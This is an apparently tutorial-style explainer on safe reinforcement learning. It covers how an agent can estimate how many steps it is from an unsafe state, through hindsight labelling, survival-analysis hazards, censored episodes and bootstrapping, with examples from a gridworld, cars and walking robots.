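# Estimating how far a reinforcement learning agent is from an unsafe state

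## What does it mean to be a number of steps from an unsafe state?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical score for what happens, and over many attempts learns to favor actions that score well. This is a problem when errors cause damage. A robot that learns to walk by falling over may break in the process, and a car can't be allowed to crash thousands of times to learn about collisions. Safe reinforcement learning tries to keep such failures rare, both during and after training. One of its ideas is to give the agent a running count of how many actions away the next failure is, such as the number of actions before a robot falls over. The count depends on more than the robot's position, as a small example shows.

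### A robot on an island

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), a paper from the AI company DeepMind, introduced a set of toy worlds for testing whether agents behave safely. In one, Island Navigation, a robot that is not waterproof has to cross an island to a goal without entering the water. The map below follows the code in DeepMind's *ai safety gridworlds* repository. W is water, # is wall, A is the start, G is the goal, and B is an empty cell used as an example.

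```
W W # # # # # #
W W . . A . . W
W W . . . . . W
W B . . . . . W
W . . G . . W W
W # # # # # # #
```

The state is the agent's situation, which here is the cell where the robot stands. In each state the agent picks an action (left, right, up or down), and a move into a wall leaves the robot where it was. A policy is the rule the agent uses to pick actions. Every move gives a reward of −1, which favors shorter routes, and reaching the goal adds 50. An episode is one attempt, which ends when the robot reaches the goal, enters the water, or has made 100 moves. The shortest route from A to G takes four moves, for a total reward of 46.

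Agents usually weigh later rewards a little less than earlier ones. A reward k steps in the future is multiplied by γᵏ, where γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. Leike and colleagues set γ to 0.99 for their agents, so the 50 points on the fourth move are worth about 48.5 at the start.

A single reward lumps speed, success and harm together. To keep harm separate, many researchers add a second number, the cost. In MASA's *Island Navigation*, a current software port of the same grid, the cost is 1 when the robot enters water and 0 otherwise. With a cost in hand, one can state the task as a constrained Markov decision process, the formulation on which Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025) base *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*. ("Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action.) The agent looks for the policy that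 earns the most reward while its expected cost stays under a limit β:

maximise E[Σ γᵗ rₜ]  subject to  E[Σ γᵗ cₜ] ≤ β

Here rₜ and cₜ are the reward and the cost at step t, and E is the average over the episodes that the policy produces. In the island example, an episode ends as soon as the robot enters the water, so the expected cost without discounting is the share of episodes that end in the water. A limit of 0.01 means that, on average, at most one episode in a hundred may end this way.

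The limit applies to an average over whole episodes, so a robot halfway across the island cannot use it to estimate how much danger it is in. For that, it needs a quantity defined for the current moment.

### Counting the steps

The unsafe set, U, contains every state the agent must avoid. On the island, U is the water. Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025) assume in *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* that an agent can recognise an unsafe state on reaching it, because either the agent receives a cost signal or the episode ends. They describe this assumption as common practice. Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) use only the end of the episode in *Arrive and Survive*, and call it a one-bit signal.

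A failure is the event of entering U. The number of steps to unsafe, T, is the number of actions from the present state to the first failure. If sₜ is the state now, then

T = min { k ≥ 0 : sₜ₊ₖ ∈ U }

and T is infinite if no failure ever comes. Probability theorists know T as a first hitting time, and *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses that name too. Li and colleagues write of a failure horizon. Control theorists often prefer "exit time", the moment at which a system leaves its safe region, and there the small print can differ: in *Advancing Frontiers of Path Integral Theory for Stochastic Optimal Control* (2025), a system that stays safe has an exit time equal to the end of the period under study, where T would be infinite.

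On the island, one policy always moves the robot right. Another moves it down to the goal's row and then sideways to the goal.

| Starting cell | Cells to the nearest water | T if the robot always moves right | T if it walks to the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 | infinite |
| B | 1 | 6 | infinite |

At B the robot has water on its left, but under the first policy it is twice as far from failure as it would be at A, because it has to cross the whole width of the island before it enters the water. Under the second policy it never enters the water. T therefore depends on both the state and the policy, so nobody can work out how many steps B is from failure without knowing how the robot will behave.

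Leike and colleagues also give the agent the cells-to-water value as side information at every step. This value is the Manhattan distance (rows plus columns) from the agent's cell to the closest water cell. On this map, it is the smallest T that any policy could produce from the agent's cell, since a robot that went straight to the nearest water would need exactly that many moves. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2018) similarly defines distance as the fewest transitions that lead from one state to another, and a "danger state" as one from which a catastrophe is within a set number of transitions.

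The smallest possible number of steps to an unsafe state is a cautious measure, and it ignores what the agent is likely to do. For instance, the MASA port labels every cell exactly one step from water as "danger". Cell B gets this label even when the robot there is three moves from the goal and heading towards it. In general, a danger label means that a person or a rule has marked a state as risky although nothing has gone wrong in it.

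### Ten metres from a wall

Distance in steps can differ greatly from distance in space, though the two are easy to confuse on a grid, where each move covers one cell. Suppose two cars are each ten metres from a wall, with no room to steer and with controllers that choose an action ten times a second. One car is heading for the wall at 20 metres per second. It covers two metres per step, so at constant speed its T is 5. Braking at 8 metres per second squared, which is hard braking on a dry road, only delays the collision from the fifth step to the sixth, because the car needs 25 metres to stop. The other car is stationary, and its T is infinite as long as it stays still. Even if its controller accelerates towards the wall at 3 metres per second squared, the car takes 26 steps to reach it.

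Neither car has failed yet, so a check for present violations would rate them the same. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) distinguishes them using two sets. The safe set contains the states that satisfy the constraint now. The feasible set for a policy contains the states from which an agent following that policy keeps satisfying the constraint. When each action has only one possible result, a state is in the feasible set exactly when its T is infinite. The moving car is in the safe set but not in any policy's feasible set, because T is finite whatever its controller does. A car's state must also include its speed, because a model given only positions could not tell these cars apart, however long it trained.

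Mani and colleagues use "distance to unsafe" and "steps to unsafe" interchangeably, which does little harm for the island but would be confusing for the cars. From here on, "steps to unsafe" means T under a given policy, unless the context makes it the smallest possible count. "Distance to unsafe" is a looser term for any measure of closeness to failure, and will be given with its unit.

### Why not just punish failure?

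The original island environment lacks the simplest signal for teaching an agent to avoid water, a visible penalty for entering it. DeepMind's code subtracts 50 points for entering the water, but only from a hidden score that the agent never sees. (The paper lists this grid among those where the hidden score and the visible reward agree, which does not match the code.) An agent that walks off the island in three moves therefore gets a visible reward of −3, while one that stays on land until time runs out gets −100. Until the agent has found the goal, it gets more visible reward by entering the water quickly than by staying on land. The MASA port makes the 50-point penalty visible, but its default settings also allow 300 moves, so an agent that enters the water quickly can still score −52, compared with −300 for one that stays on land until time runs out.

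Leike and colleagues trained two standard agents of the time, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps each. Both learned to solve the island, but only after stepping into the water more than 100 times. Neither algorithm could handle the distance to water as a constraint, so they did not use that information. An agent that has found the goal faces no real conflict between reaching it quickly and avoiding the water, because one of the shortest routes stays three cells from the water all the way. *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (2025) makes the related point that moving away from the goal and moving towards the water coincide in this grid. The island therefore tests how much damage an agent does while it learns.

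A larger visible penalty would repair the arithmetic, but it would still come late and only once. If an episode ends in the water on its sixtieth move, nothing marks the other 59 moves as leading there, and the agent has to work out which of them mattered. Researchers call such a signal sparse. In *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL*, Gelo, Nangue Tasse and colleagues (2026) recorded 5,000 episodes in a highway simulator, attached one cost label to each unsafe episode, at its first violation, and trained a cost critic, a network that predicts future cost. The critic predicted almost no cost except at the violation itself, even in states where the car was already dangerously close to other vehicles.

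Gelo and colleagues then spread the same label backwards over the episode, in proportion to how much each step raised a model's prediction of failure. With this change, the predicted cost rose gradually as the car approached traffic. They report that violations fell roughly fivefold across the driving task and a robot-arm task. They also prove that the single label and the spread-out version have the same best policy, so the late penalty describes the task correctly but is hard to learn from.

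Reinforcement learning algorithms are designed to carry delayed consequences backwards. An agent that drowns after stepping left should learn to value that step less, then the step before it, and so on back along the path. This works in a small world, where the agent can keep a table of every state. Lipton and colleagues describe how it breaks down when a neural network replaces the table. As the agent improves, it fails less often, so failures drop out of the stored experience on which it trains. The network then forgets them, and the agent repeats the old mistake. Bigger penalties do not help, because the agent forgets those too.

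Knowing the number of steps to an unsafe state can also give the agent time to react. Physical systems seldom jump straight into disaster: "A car cannot be parked this second, underwater one second later," as Lipton and colleagues put it. If any state could follow any other, every state would be one step from failure and T would be useless as a warning. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (Ju, Peters and Arenz, 2026) gives the example of a walking robot that scuffs a foot. Nothing bad happens at first, but several steps later the robot may be unable to recover. A signal that changes at the scuff leaves time for a correction, unlike a penalty given when the robot falls.

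An experiment on the island gives some direct evidence that a graded signal helps. In *LMPriors* (2022), a language model judged whether each distance from the water, from 0 to 3 cells, was good, bad or neutral, and those judgements shaped the agent's reward. The agent still entered the water about 2,900 times during training, compared with about 8,300 times for an agent without the shaping. However, the environment provided the true distance. Outside a toy world, an agent would have to estimate it from its own record of failures.

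Agents can use such an estimate in different ways. Lipton and colleagues turn it into a penalty that lowers the value of states close to a catastrophe before anything goes wrong. Mani and colleagues leave the reward unchanged and give the policy the estimate as an extra input alongside the usual observation. Ju and colleagues use theirs in a filter that checks each action the policy proposes and, if predicted safety would fall too far, changes the action as little as possible.

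## How can an agent learn the distance without labels of danger?

The number of steps to the next failure is usually unknown during an episode, but a program can count them afterwards. In hindsight labelling, the program stores every state the agent visits and, after a failure, labels each one with the number of steps from it to that failure. A neural network then learns to predict this number from the state alone, so that in later episodes the agent has an estimate before a failure occurs.

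### Counting back from a failure

If an agent starts in state s₀ and enters an unsafe state at step 6, then s₅ was one action away from failure, s₄ was two, and s₀ was six. Methods that use these counts as labels usually cap them at a safety horizon, the largest number of steps the estimate covers. With a safety horizon of 4, the labels for s₀ through s₆ are 4, 4, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0.

Keswani and Bhattacharyya (2025), in *Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations*, set out the procedure line by line for cars in simulated traffic. Slightly simplified, it is one pass from the end of the episode to the beginning:

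```
next_failure = infinity
for t from the last step back to 0:
    if cost[t] > 0:
        next_failure = t
    label[t] = min(next_failure - t, horizon)
```

If an episode continues after a failure, each state's label is the number of steps until the next failure. For example, if failures occur at steps 6 and 10, then s₇, s₈ and s₉ get the labels 3, 2 and 1.

Now take a second episode, in which the agent makes six moves and reaches its goal without failing. The variable `next_failure` stays at infinity, so the cap applies everywhere and all seven states get the label 4. The same number now covers three different situations. In the first episode, s₂ was exactly four steps from failure and s₀ was six steps from it, while in the second no failure came at all. (An episode can also stop because time ran out, in which case "no failure" is a weaker fact than it looks.)

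### Three labelling rules

Researchers have turned such records into training labels in at least three ways, which differ in how much of the count they keep.

Lipton and colleagues reduce the distance to a yes-or-no label. They train a network, called the fear model, to estimate the probability of a catastrophe within k steps, where the designer chooses k. After a catastrophe, the program puts the last k states before it into a store of danger states, labeled 1, and the earlier ones into a store of safe states, labeled 0. If the episode was shorter than k steps, all its states count as danger. Each training batch takes half its examples from each store, so the network keeps training on danger states even after the agent has become good at avoiding them.

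Under this rule, a state one step from catastrophe gets the same label as a state k steps from it. The predictions can still be graded, because similar states may end up in both stores. Lipton and colleagues noticed this in Cart-Pole, a standard task in which a moving cart balances an upright pole. With a small k, some training runs went badly. In those runs, the fear model gave a nonzero probability of danger for exactly the five moves before the catastrophe, when it was too late to correct course. In the better runs, it often gave probabilities between 0.1 and 0.5. The researchers suspect that this gradation between mild and certain danger gave the agent a richer signal, and they settled on a k of 20 for the task.

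Mani and colleagues keep the count itself, up to the safety horizon H. Their steps-to-cost model takes a state and outputs a probability for each possible number of steps to the next failure. The last layer of the network is a softmax, which turns any list of numbers into positive numbers that add up to 1. Training minimises this loss:

L(s) = − Σₜ 1[δ(s) = t] · log Sₜ(s),  for t = 1, …, H

Here δ(s) is the recorded label, Sₜ(s) is the probability that the network assigns to a count of t, and 1[…] is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Only the term where t equals δ(s) remains, so the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability assigned to the recorded label. If the failure came after three steps and the network assigned that count a probability of 0.5, the loss is 0.69. If the probability was 0.05, the loss is 3.0. This is the cross-entropy loss, the usual choice for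 classification.

A whole distribution is useful because the same state can lead to different outcomes. Suppose an agent passes through one state ten times, with a horizon of 40. Three times it fails two steps later, and the other seven times it does not fail within the horizon. The average label is 28.6, a number of steps that never occurred. The loss is lowest when the network gives a probability of 0.3 to two steps and 0.7 to the last category. Mani and colleagues note that in a small grid such as the island, the model amounts to a table of how often each count followed each state. One drawback is that cross-entropy treats the counts as unordered categories. When the true count is 3, probability placed on 4 raises the loss as much as probability placed on 40.

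Mani and colleagues group the counts into bins of four, with a horizon of 40 or 80 depending on the task, which leaves ten or twenty outputs. The last bin also stands for "no failure seen". They interpret its probability as the chance that the agent stays safe throughout the horizon, but this is only roughly right under the binning formula that Keswani and Bhattacharyya give. With a horizon of 40 and bins of four, that formula puts failures 36 to 39 steps away in the same bin as no failure at all. A failure that distant is seldom urgent, but with a horizon of 4 and bins of two, a failure only two steps away would be in the same bin as no failure.

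The third rule comes from Ju and colleagues' work on walking robots. Their receding-horizon critic is a network that predicts whether the robot will get through the next H steps without a terminal event such as a fall. The label is yes or no, as in the fear model, but the loss weights an unsafe example n steps before the failure by 0.95ⁿ and a safe example by 1. Ju and colleagues argue that an unsafe label is more reliable when the failure follows soon after.

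The weight changes the prediction for a state that has had both safe and unsafe outcomes. Suppose a state occurs twice, once in a safe stretch and once 25 steps before a fall. The best prediction is a 50% chance of staying safe without weights, but 78% with them, because the fall then counts as only 0.28 of an example. Other parts of the training make the predictions more cautious. For example, four fifths of each batch comes from a separate store of unsafe examples.

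The table shows the results of the three rules for the episode with a failure at step 6. Here k and both horizons are 4, there are no bins, and a failure exactly four steps away counts as inside the critic's window.

| State | Steps to unsafe | Fear model | Steps-to-cost model | Receding-horizon critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s₀ | 6 | safe | 4 | safe, weight 1 |
| s₁ | 5 | safe | 4 | safe, weight 1 |
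| s₂ | 4 | danger | 4 | unsafe, weight 0.81 |
| s₃ | 3 | danger | 3 | unsafe, weight 0.86 |
| s₄ | 2 | danger | 2 | unsafe, weight 0.90 |
| s₅ | 1 | danger | 1 | unsafe, weight 0.95 |

The rules differ most on s₂. Two of them mark it as dangerous, and the steps-to-cost model gives it the same label as every state in a safe episode.

Some evidence suggests that the choice of labelling rule affects how early a warning comes. Ju and colleagues compared their critic with SafeFall, a fall predictor for humanoid robots. SafeFall's rule, as they applied it, marks the first two thirds of an episode as safe, the last five steps (a tenth of a second) as unsafe, and the rest as ambiguous. On flat ground, with random pushes, the critic predicted falls 30 steps (0.6 seconds) ahead on average, against 12 steps for SafeFall. On uneven ground the figures were 25 and 17. The critic also missed fewer unsafe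 episodes on flat ground (8% against 17%) but raised more false alarms (7% against 2%). The labels may explain only part of this gap, because the critic also combines five networks and leans towards the most pessimistic of them.

### Why counts can stand in for danger labels

Near misses are hard to label as dangerous or safe because observers may disagree, for example about a car that passes a cyclist with 80 centimetres to spare. Hindsight labelling avoids this judgement because it needs only the time of each failure. With a horizon of 40 steps, one crash gives about 40 labelled states, graded from imminent to distant, without any manual labelling.

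That number overstates the evidence, though, because successive states in an episode are similar and all 40 labels depend on a single crash. *Certified Safety Curation* (2026), a paper on selecting safe episodes from stored data, allows a rough check. It trains a filter on 200 episodes, each labelled by whether its total cost exceeded a budget. Copying each episode's label to all its states gives about 200,000 labelled states. When the filter was trained on only 1% of these states, still drawn from all 200 episodes, the share of unsafe episodes among those it selected rose only from 0.29 to 0.35. The paper's explanation is that a few easily separated features determine safety in these tasks, so the result may not apply to harder ones. The experiment also used yes-or-no labels instead of step counts. Still, it suggests that the number of different crashes on record is a better measure of what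 a network can learn than the number of labelled states.

The alternative is to ask people. *Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (2022) considers an evaluator who says whether a given action in a given state is safe. These answers can be expensive, so the method tries to request as few as possible. They are also hard to extend to states that nobody has judged. If one state is safe and another is not, the boundary could lie anywhere between them, whereas numeric values would show safety declining on the way to it. Step counts have some of this advantage because they are numeric.

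An evaluator can save effort by judging longer stretches of an episode. Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, divide an episode into segments and ask the evaluator to label each segment unsafe if it contains any unsafe state, and safe otherwise. Every state then inherits its segment's label. This labels every unsafe state correctly but mislabels the safe states that share a segment with one. Even with ample data, the method classes a safe state as unsafe if it appears more often in unsafe segments than in safe ones. Only single-state segments are certain to prevent this error, but they require the most work from the evaluator.

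In one comparison, Chirra and colleagues' method needed about 1,950 queries. They had to collect feedback state by state for driving and for tasks with small obstacles. A script with access to the simulator's true cost gave all the feedback, so the experiments do not show how consistent human evaluators would be.

Low, Gong and Kumar (2025), in *TraCeS*, work with verdicts on everything the agent has done so far in an episode: acceptable or not. In the longer tasks there is one verdict every 20 steps. If the first 20 steps are acceptable and the first 40 are not, the violation happened somewhere between steps 21 and 40, and a network has to work out where. It does so by writing the probability that the episode is still acceptable as a product with one factor per step:

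P(acceptable up to step t) = p₀ · p₁ · … · pₜ

Each factor lies between 0 and 1, and a factor far below 1 marks a step that sharply lowered the probability. The method needed verdicts on roughly 2,600 to 8,800 episodes, depending on the task, and the simulator provided most of these too. In a small additional study, a person judged whether a simulated running robot fell within 150 steps. With 100 labelled episodes per training run, the method broke the constraint less often than two alternatives.

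Hindsight labelling needs none of these verdicts and identifies the exact step of the failure. But a human verdict can include a judgement that no sensor supplies. Low and colleagues give the example of a car that leaves its lane to avoid a pothole, which may be fine at low speed and unacceptable at high speed on a clear road. A program that counts every lane departure as a failure would label the steps before both departures the same way. However, the factors that Low and colleagues learn mostly drop close to the violation itself, so they help to locate a failure but give little indication of how early one could have predicted it. People's verdicts could train a failure detector, and a program could then count back from the failures that the detector finds.

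Engineers can also write down in advance what counts as dangerous. Marchesini, Marzari and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning by Verifying Task-Level Properties*, gave a small wheeled robot rules such as "if there is an obstacle close in front, do not go forward". They defined "close" by measuring how much room the robot needs to turn away at full speed. When a rule covers the robot's current state, a program samples other states covered by the same rule and checks how often the policy would choose the forbidden action. That share becomes a graded penalty, available before the first collision. On an unfamiliar course, robots trained with this penalty had an average cost of 17.9, compared with 25.5 for robots trained with a plain collision penalty, and they also reached more goals.

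Such rules require someone who knows the robot well, and even then, Marchesini and colleagues found that the robot got into unsafe states that none of their rules covered. Their program therefore adds a rule after each unsafe event against repeating the action near that state, so the hand-built method also comes to depend on a record of failures. For a simulated drone, whose rules were hard to write by hand, they used only these automatic rules.

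### Problems with counting back

Hindsight labelling removes the need for danger labels, but something still has to detect the failure. This is easy when a robot drops a pen or when a player loses a life in an Atari game, which Lipton and colleagues defined as a catastrophe in their experiments. They describe the ability to recognise catastrophes after the fact as "a small amount of prior knowledge". That seems fair for falls and collisions, but much less so for aggressive lane changes and risky overtaking, which Chirra and colleagues cite as behaviour that is hard to capture in a cost function. If the detector misses a crash, the program labels the whole approach to it as safe, so one missed failure can produce 40 wrong labels. If the end of an episode serves as the failure signal, the program must also distinguish failing from reaching the goal.

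The agent also has to fail, probably many times, before a steps-to-cost model gives useful estimates, because a new model has no failures to count back from. When Mani and colleagues trained a simulated robot hand to turn a pen, even the variant with the fewest failures dropped it more than 4,600 times. That is tolerable in a simulator but would be unacceptable for a car on a public road.

People can label dangers before they occur. In *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019), a user judges imaginary behaviour generated by a program. In a simple navigation task, the resulting model recognised every unsafe state in a test set, even though the agent had visited none during training. Counting back needs a failure to count from, although failures in a simulator or an earlier task can provide a start.

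States near a hazard that the agent has never met also get labeled as safe. If a robot has walked along the edge of a cliff a hundred times without falling, it has recorded a hundred episodes of "no failure" for that path. A hand-written rule about edges would serve it better than those labels. Mani and colleagues describe a related case, which they consider untypical of most robots. An agent that enters a long one-way track ending in an unsafe state is certain to fail, but the model rates the entrance as safe because the failure is so many steps away.

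The count also doesn't show what caused a failure, because it records only that one state came before another. Suppose a car is waiting at a red light when another car hits it from behind. The program gives the last seconds of waiting a falling series of counts, as if waiting had led to the crash. If the car has also waited at thousands of lights without incident, the network will correct this by putting most of the probability on "no failure". The correction works only for states that often occur in safe episodes, which is the condition that Chirra and colleagues derived for their segments, so unusual states may never get it. The program can also make the opposite error and label a state as safe when the decisive mistake happened there, before the horizon began.

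An estimate used as a warning does not need to identify causes. If waiting at a particular junction often ends in a collision, that is worth knowing whoever is at fault. But if the estimate is used as a penalty, the agent may learn to avoid harmless behaviour.

Step counts also don't measure severity. Mani and colleagues acknowledge that they do not consider degrees of safety. In the driving experiments of Keswani and Bhattacharyya, hitting a pedestrian, hitting a vehicle and leaving the road all have a cost of 2. Giving them different positive costs would not change the labels, because the program checks only whether the cost is above zero. A car three steps from scraping a kerb therefore appears to be in more danger than one ten steps from hitting a person.

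More detailed labels do not always help. *Certified Safety Curation* also trained its filter on the numeric cost of the same 200 episodes and found no benefit over the yes-or-no labels, but that filter only had to judge whether an episode stayed within a budget. When an agent has to choose between two possible failures, severity matters, and a yes-or-no label does not record it. Low and colleagues leave graded severity to future work. One simple remedy would be for the network to predict the steps to each kind of failure separately, such as a scrape and a serious collision. The detector would then have to distinguish between them, and since serious collisions are presumably rarer, the network would have fewer examples of them to learn from.

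## What should be learned from episodes that end without a failure?

Many training episodes end only because time runs out. Suppose a walking robot is still upright when its episode reaches the limit of 1,000 steps. With a horizon of 40, the hindsight rule labels the state at step 995 safe for all 40 steps, even though the program recorded only five more. Each of the last 40 states gets a label that covers steps the program never recorded. Those states are about 4% of the episode, but they would be about 40% with a limit of 100 moves, as on the island.

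The harm from labelling the last states before a time limit "safe" depends on which states they are. If the robot passes through similar states early and late in an episode, the early visits supply better labels and outnumber the late ones. But if it reaches a patch of steep ground only shortly before the time limit, almost every label for that ground will be "safe", whatever would have happened next. Some methods accept this error, including that of Li and colleagues, which counts a time-limit cut-off as survival.

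### Ten visits to one state

Suppose an agent has passed through a state ten times. Two visits led to a failure at step 3. In four others, the time limit ended the episode after step 2. The last four continued to the end of the horizon without a failure. How likely is a failure by step 3?

Only six of the ten visits were still under observation at step 3, and two of them failed, which gives 2/6, or 0.33. Counting every visit without a failure as safe gives 2/10, or 0.20, but this includes the four short visits, which contain no information about step 3.

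Discarding the short visits gives the same answer here only because no visit failed before the cut-off. If two more visits are added that fail at step 1, discarding the four short visits leaves four failures in eight, or 0.50. This estimate is too high because it ignores the evidence that the discarded visits got through step 1. Calculating the failure rate separately for each step corrects this. At step 1, 2 of 12 visits fail. At step 2, none of the remaining 10 fail, and at step 3, 2 of the 6 still under observation fail. The chance of getting through all three steps is 10/12 × 10/10 × 4/6 = 0.56, so the chance of failure is 0.44.

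If the time limit is fixed, another, cruder solution is to ignore every state within 40 steps of it, even those followed by a failure. This wastes data but doesn't favour either outcome.

### Learning from a lower bound

The step-by-step calculation comes from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies the time until an event, such as a patient's death or a machine's breakdown. If observation stops before the event, statisticians call the record censored. A censored record gives a lower bound on the time to the event. For example, a visit cut off after step 2 shows that T, the number of steps to failure, is more than 2.

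Two functions describe T. The survival function S(k) is the probability of getting through the first k steps without failing. The hazard h(k) is the probability of failing at step k, given no failure before it:

S(k) = P(T > k)  and  h(k) = P(T = k | T ≥ k)

Each can be calculated from the other. For a state that is not itself unsafe,

S(k) = (1 − h(1)) · (1 − h(2)) · … · (1 − h(k))  and  P(T = k) = h(k) · S(k − 1)

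To learn the hazards, a program looks for the values that make the whole record most probable. A visit that failed at step k contributes P(T = k), and a visit cut off after step c contributes P(T > c). Taking minus the logarithm gives the loss for each visit:

failure at step k:  −log h(k) − Σ log(1 − h(j)),  for j = 1, …, k − 1

cut off after step c:  −Σ log(1 − h(j)),  for j = 1, …, c

A cut-off visit therefore lowers the estimated hazard at the steps the program observed and does not affect later ones. In the original example, the part of the likelihood that involves step 3 is h(3)² · (1 − h(3))⁴, which is largest when h(3) is 1/3.

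This requires few changes to existing methods. Maystre and Russo (2022) note in *Temporally-Consistent Survival Analysis* that it amounts to yes-or-no classification, in which every observed step is one example and steps after the cut-off have a weight of zero. The steps-to-cost model of Mani and colleagues could use the same likelihood without a new network. For a state cut off after five steps, the loss would be the negative logarithm of the total probability assigned to all counts above five. The loss would then be the same whether the network predicted a failure at step 6 or no failure at all, whereas the hindsight label rewards only the last category.

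### Time to a goal and time to a fall

Some reinforcement learning agents already learn from this likelihood, but they predict a success rather than a failure. *SVL* (Nguimatsia Tiofack, Schramm and colleagues, 2026) trained a network on stored episodes of simulated robots walking through mazes to predict how long a robot would take to reach a goal. Any state the robot visited can serve as a goal in hindsight, so a single walk provides many exact arrival times. If the robot does not reach a goal before the record ends, the walk provides a lower bound on the arrival time.

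The network outputs hazards for bins of time that get longer further into the future. Such bins would suit failures too, since the difference between failing in two steps and failing in six usually matters more than the difference between 32 and 36. From the hazards, the program calculates the value of a state as −Σ γᵗ S(t), where S(t) is now the probability that the robot is still on its way at step t. States from which the robot tends to arrive sooner get higher values.

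In the largest humanoid maze, where a route can take 3,000 steps, the resulting policy reached its goal 81% of the time, compared with 12% for a method that used the same two-level policy but learned values differently.

*Survival Reinforcement Learning* (Nguimatsia Tiofack, Le Hellard and colleagues, May 2026) extended the approach to agents that collect their own data as they learn. The first humanoid reached its goal in every test episode but lunged at it and fell on arrival. The time to the goal does not reflect what happens afterwards. The researchers then redefined the event as staying at the goal for 32 steps in a row, and the humanoid learned to slow down. With the largest network, it spent nearly 600 of 1,000 steps at the goal.

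The hazards, the likelihood and the bins would all work for predicting failures too, but relabelling would not. It relies on being able to treat any visited state as a goal, and a program can't treat a harmless state as a crash. A failure model would therefore have only real failures as events, and nearly all the rest of its data would be lower bounds on the time to failure.

If the robot stops when it reaches a goal, it can't fall later in the episode, so reaching the goal is different from running out of time. Suppose that out of ten visits to a state, five reach the goal at step 2 and one of the other five fails at step 3. Treating the arrivals as cut-offs gives a failure rate of 1/5, but only 1/10 of the visits end in failure. The 1/5 rate would be appropriate if the robot normally received a new goal and kept walking under similar conditions. Statisticians handle several kinds of ending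 with a competing-risks model, which gives each its own hazard.

The same problem affects predictions of the time to a goal, because a robot that has fallen will not reach the goal later. Nguimatsia Tiofack and colleagues acknowledge that failures break the assumptions behind their likelihood. They leave for future work a model that treats goals and failures as separate outcomes, which they consider particularly relevant to safety-critical robots. They show that a network can learn arrival times from censored episodes, but do not test whether it can predict falls.

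*ChronoSRL* (Bohlinger and Peters, 2026) partly distinguishes falls from cut-offs. Its network has a second output that predicts whether the robot will be at its goal at each future step. After a fall, the training data records "not at the goal" for the rest of the observation window. Without this output, the humanoid often fell after reaching the goal and spent about 40% less time there. But the output also rewards staying at the goal, so we can't tell from this experiment how much of the gain came from treating falls differently from cut-offs.

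Earlier work did use censored data to postpone a bad event. *Q-learning with censored data* (2012) estimates the expected remaining survival time, up to a fixed maximum, at each stage of a sequence of decisions, and looks for the policy that maximizes it.

### Borrowing an estimate from the next state

A program can also learn about the steps after a cut-off from other episodes. If the state contains everything relevant to the future, then

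S(k | s) = E[ S(k − 1 | s′) ]

where s′ is the next state, and S is 0 if that state is unsafe. In words, the chance of surviving 40 steps from here equals the average chance of surviving 39 steps from wherever the agent goes next. Building one estimate from another in this way is called bootstrapping. For a state just before the time limit, the program needs to have seen only one more step, provided that it has seen states like the next one in the middle of other episodes.

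Maystre and Russo turned this equation into a training method. For each recorded move, the target for the first step is what happened, and the targets for later steps are the model's predictions at the next state, shifted by one step. The program fits the model to these targets, calculates new ones and repeats.

A simulation of medical treatments shows the benefit of bootstrapping. Each treatment has ten patients, followed for at most five steps. After the first step, a patient is either healthy, with a 2% risk per step of the event being predicted, or sick, with a 4% risk. The treatments differ only in how often they lead to each condition. With about one event per treatment, counting outcomes directly ranks the treatments poorly, and adding treatments does not help. Bootstrapping pools the healthy patients from all treatments, and likewise the sick ones, so its ranking improves as treatments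 are added, even though each still has only ten patients. A robot could benefit in the same way if many rarely visited states lead into a few common ones.

On a synthetic random-walk dataset, Maystre and Russo estimate that bootstrapping needs about a quarter as much data as labelling every state with its remaining time. Bootstrapping also produced a better model from the records of 312 liver patients. Their proof that the method converges covers only models that fit each future step separately, but they never saw it fail to converge in practice.

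Bootstrapping can spread errors, because a wrong prediction at one state becomes part of the target for the state before it, and so on back through the episode. If each step adds an error of up to one percentage point, a 40-step estimate could be off by as much as 40 points. Bootstrapping also depends more heavily on the state being complete. If a car's state leaves out its speed, the program will give a fast car the average estimate for all cars at the next position.

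The method that reached only 12% in the large humanoid maze learns its values by bootstrapping, and Nguimatsia Tiofack and colleagues attribute the gap to compounding errors. But the ranking reversed in a large ant maze where the data consisted of short stretches that the agent had to combine. The bootstrapped method succeeded 67% of the time there, against 31% for theirs, which makes sense because no single record covers the whole route. For failures, this suggests that bootstrapping helps most when episodes are short compared with the safety horizon.

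A neural network adds another difficulty, because if the program calculates the targets from the network it is training, every update also changes the targets. Vargas Vieyra and Frossard (2024), in *Deep End-to-End Survival Analysis with Temporal Consistency*, calculate them from a second network that slowly follows the first, a standard technique in reinforcement learning. They tested it on aircraft engines, truck repairs, music listeners and a synthetic dataset. With one type of model, bootstrapping from the second network gave better predictions than bootstrapping from the first in 62 of 68 comparisons.

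With a second type of model, the delayed copy did better in 63 of 68 such comparisons, but training without bootstrapping was best of all in 24, mostly on the truck data. In a test with sequences of up to 100 steps, updating the copy very slowly or immediately gave worse predictions than updating it with a moderate delay. None of these datasets came from an agent whose behaviour changed as it learned, which would be another source of change in the network's training targets.

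### When the cut-off is itself a warning

All these corrections assume that, given the agent's state, the reason for a cut-off is unrelated to how close the agent was to failing. This is generally true of a fixed time limit, but not when a person takes the wheel to prevent a crash.

In the ten-visit example, a supervisor, rather than the time limit, might have ended four visits after step 2. If all four cars were about to crash, the failure rate without the supervisor would have been 6/10, not 2/6. If all four interventions were unnecessary, it would have been 2/10. The recorded times are the same in both cases, so no formula that uses only those times can determine which rate is correct.

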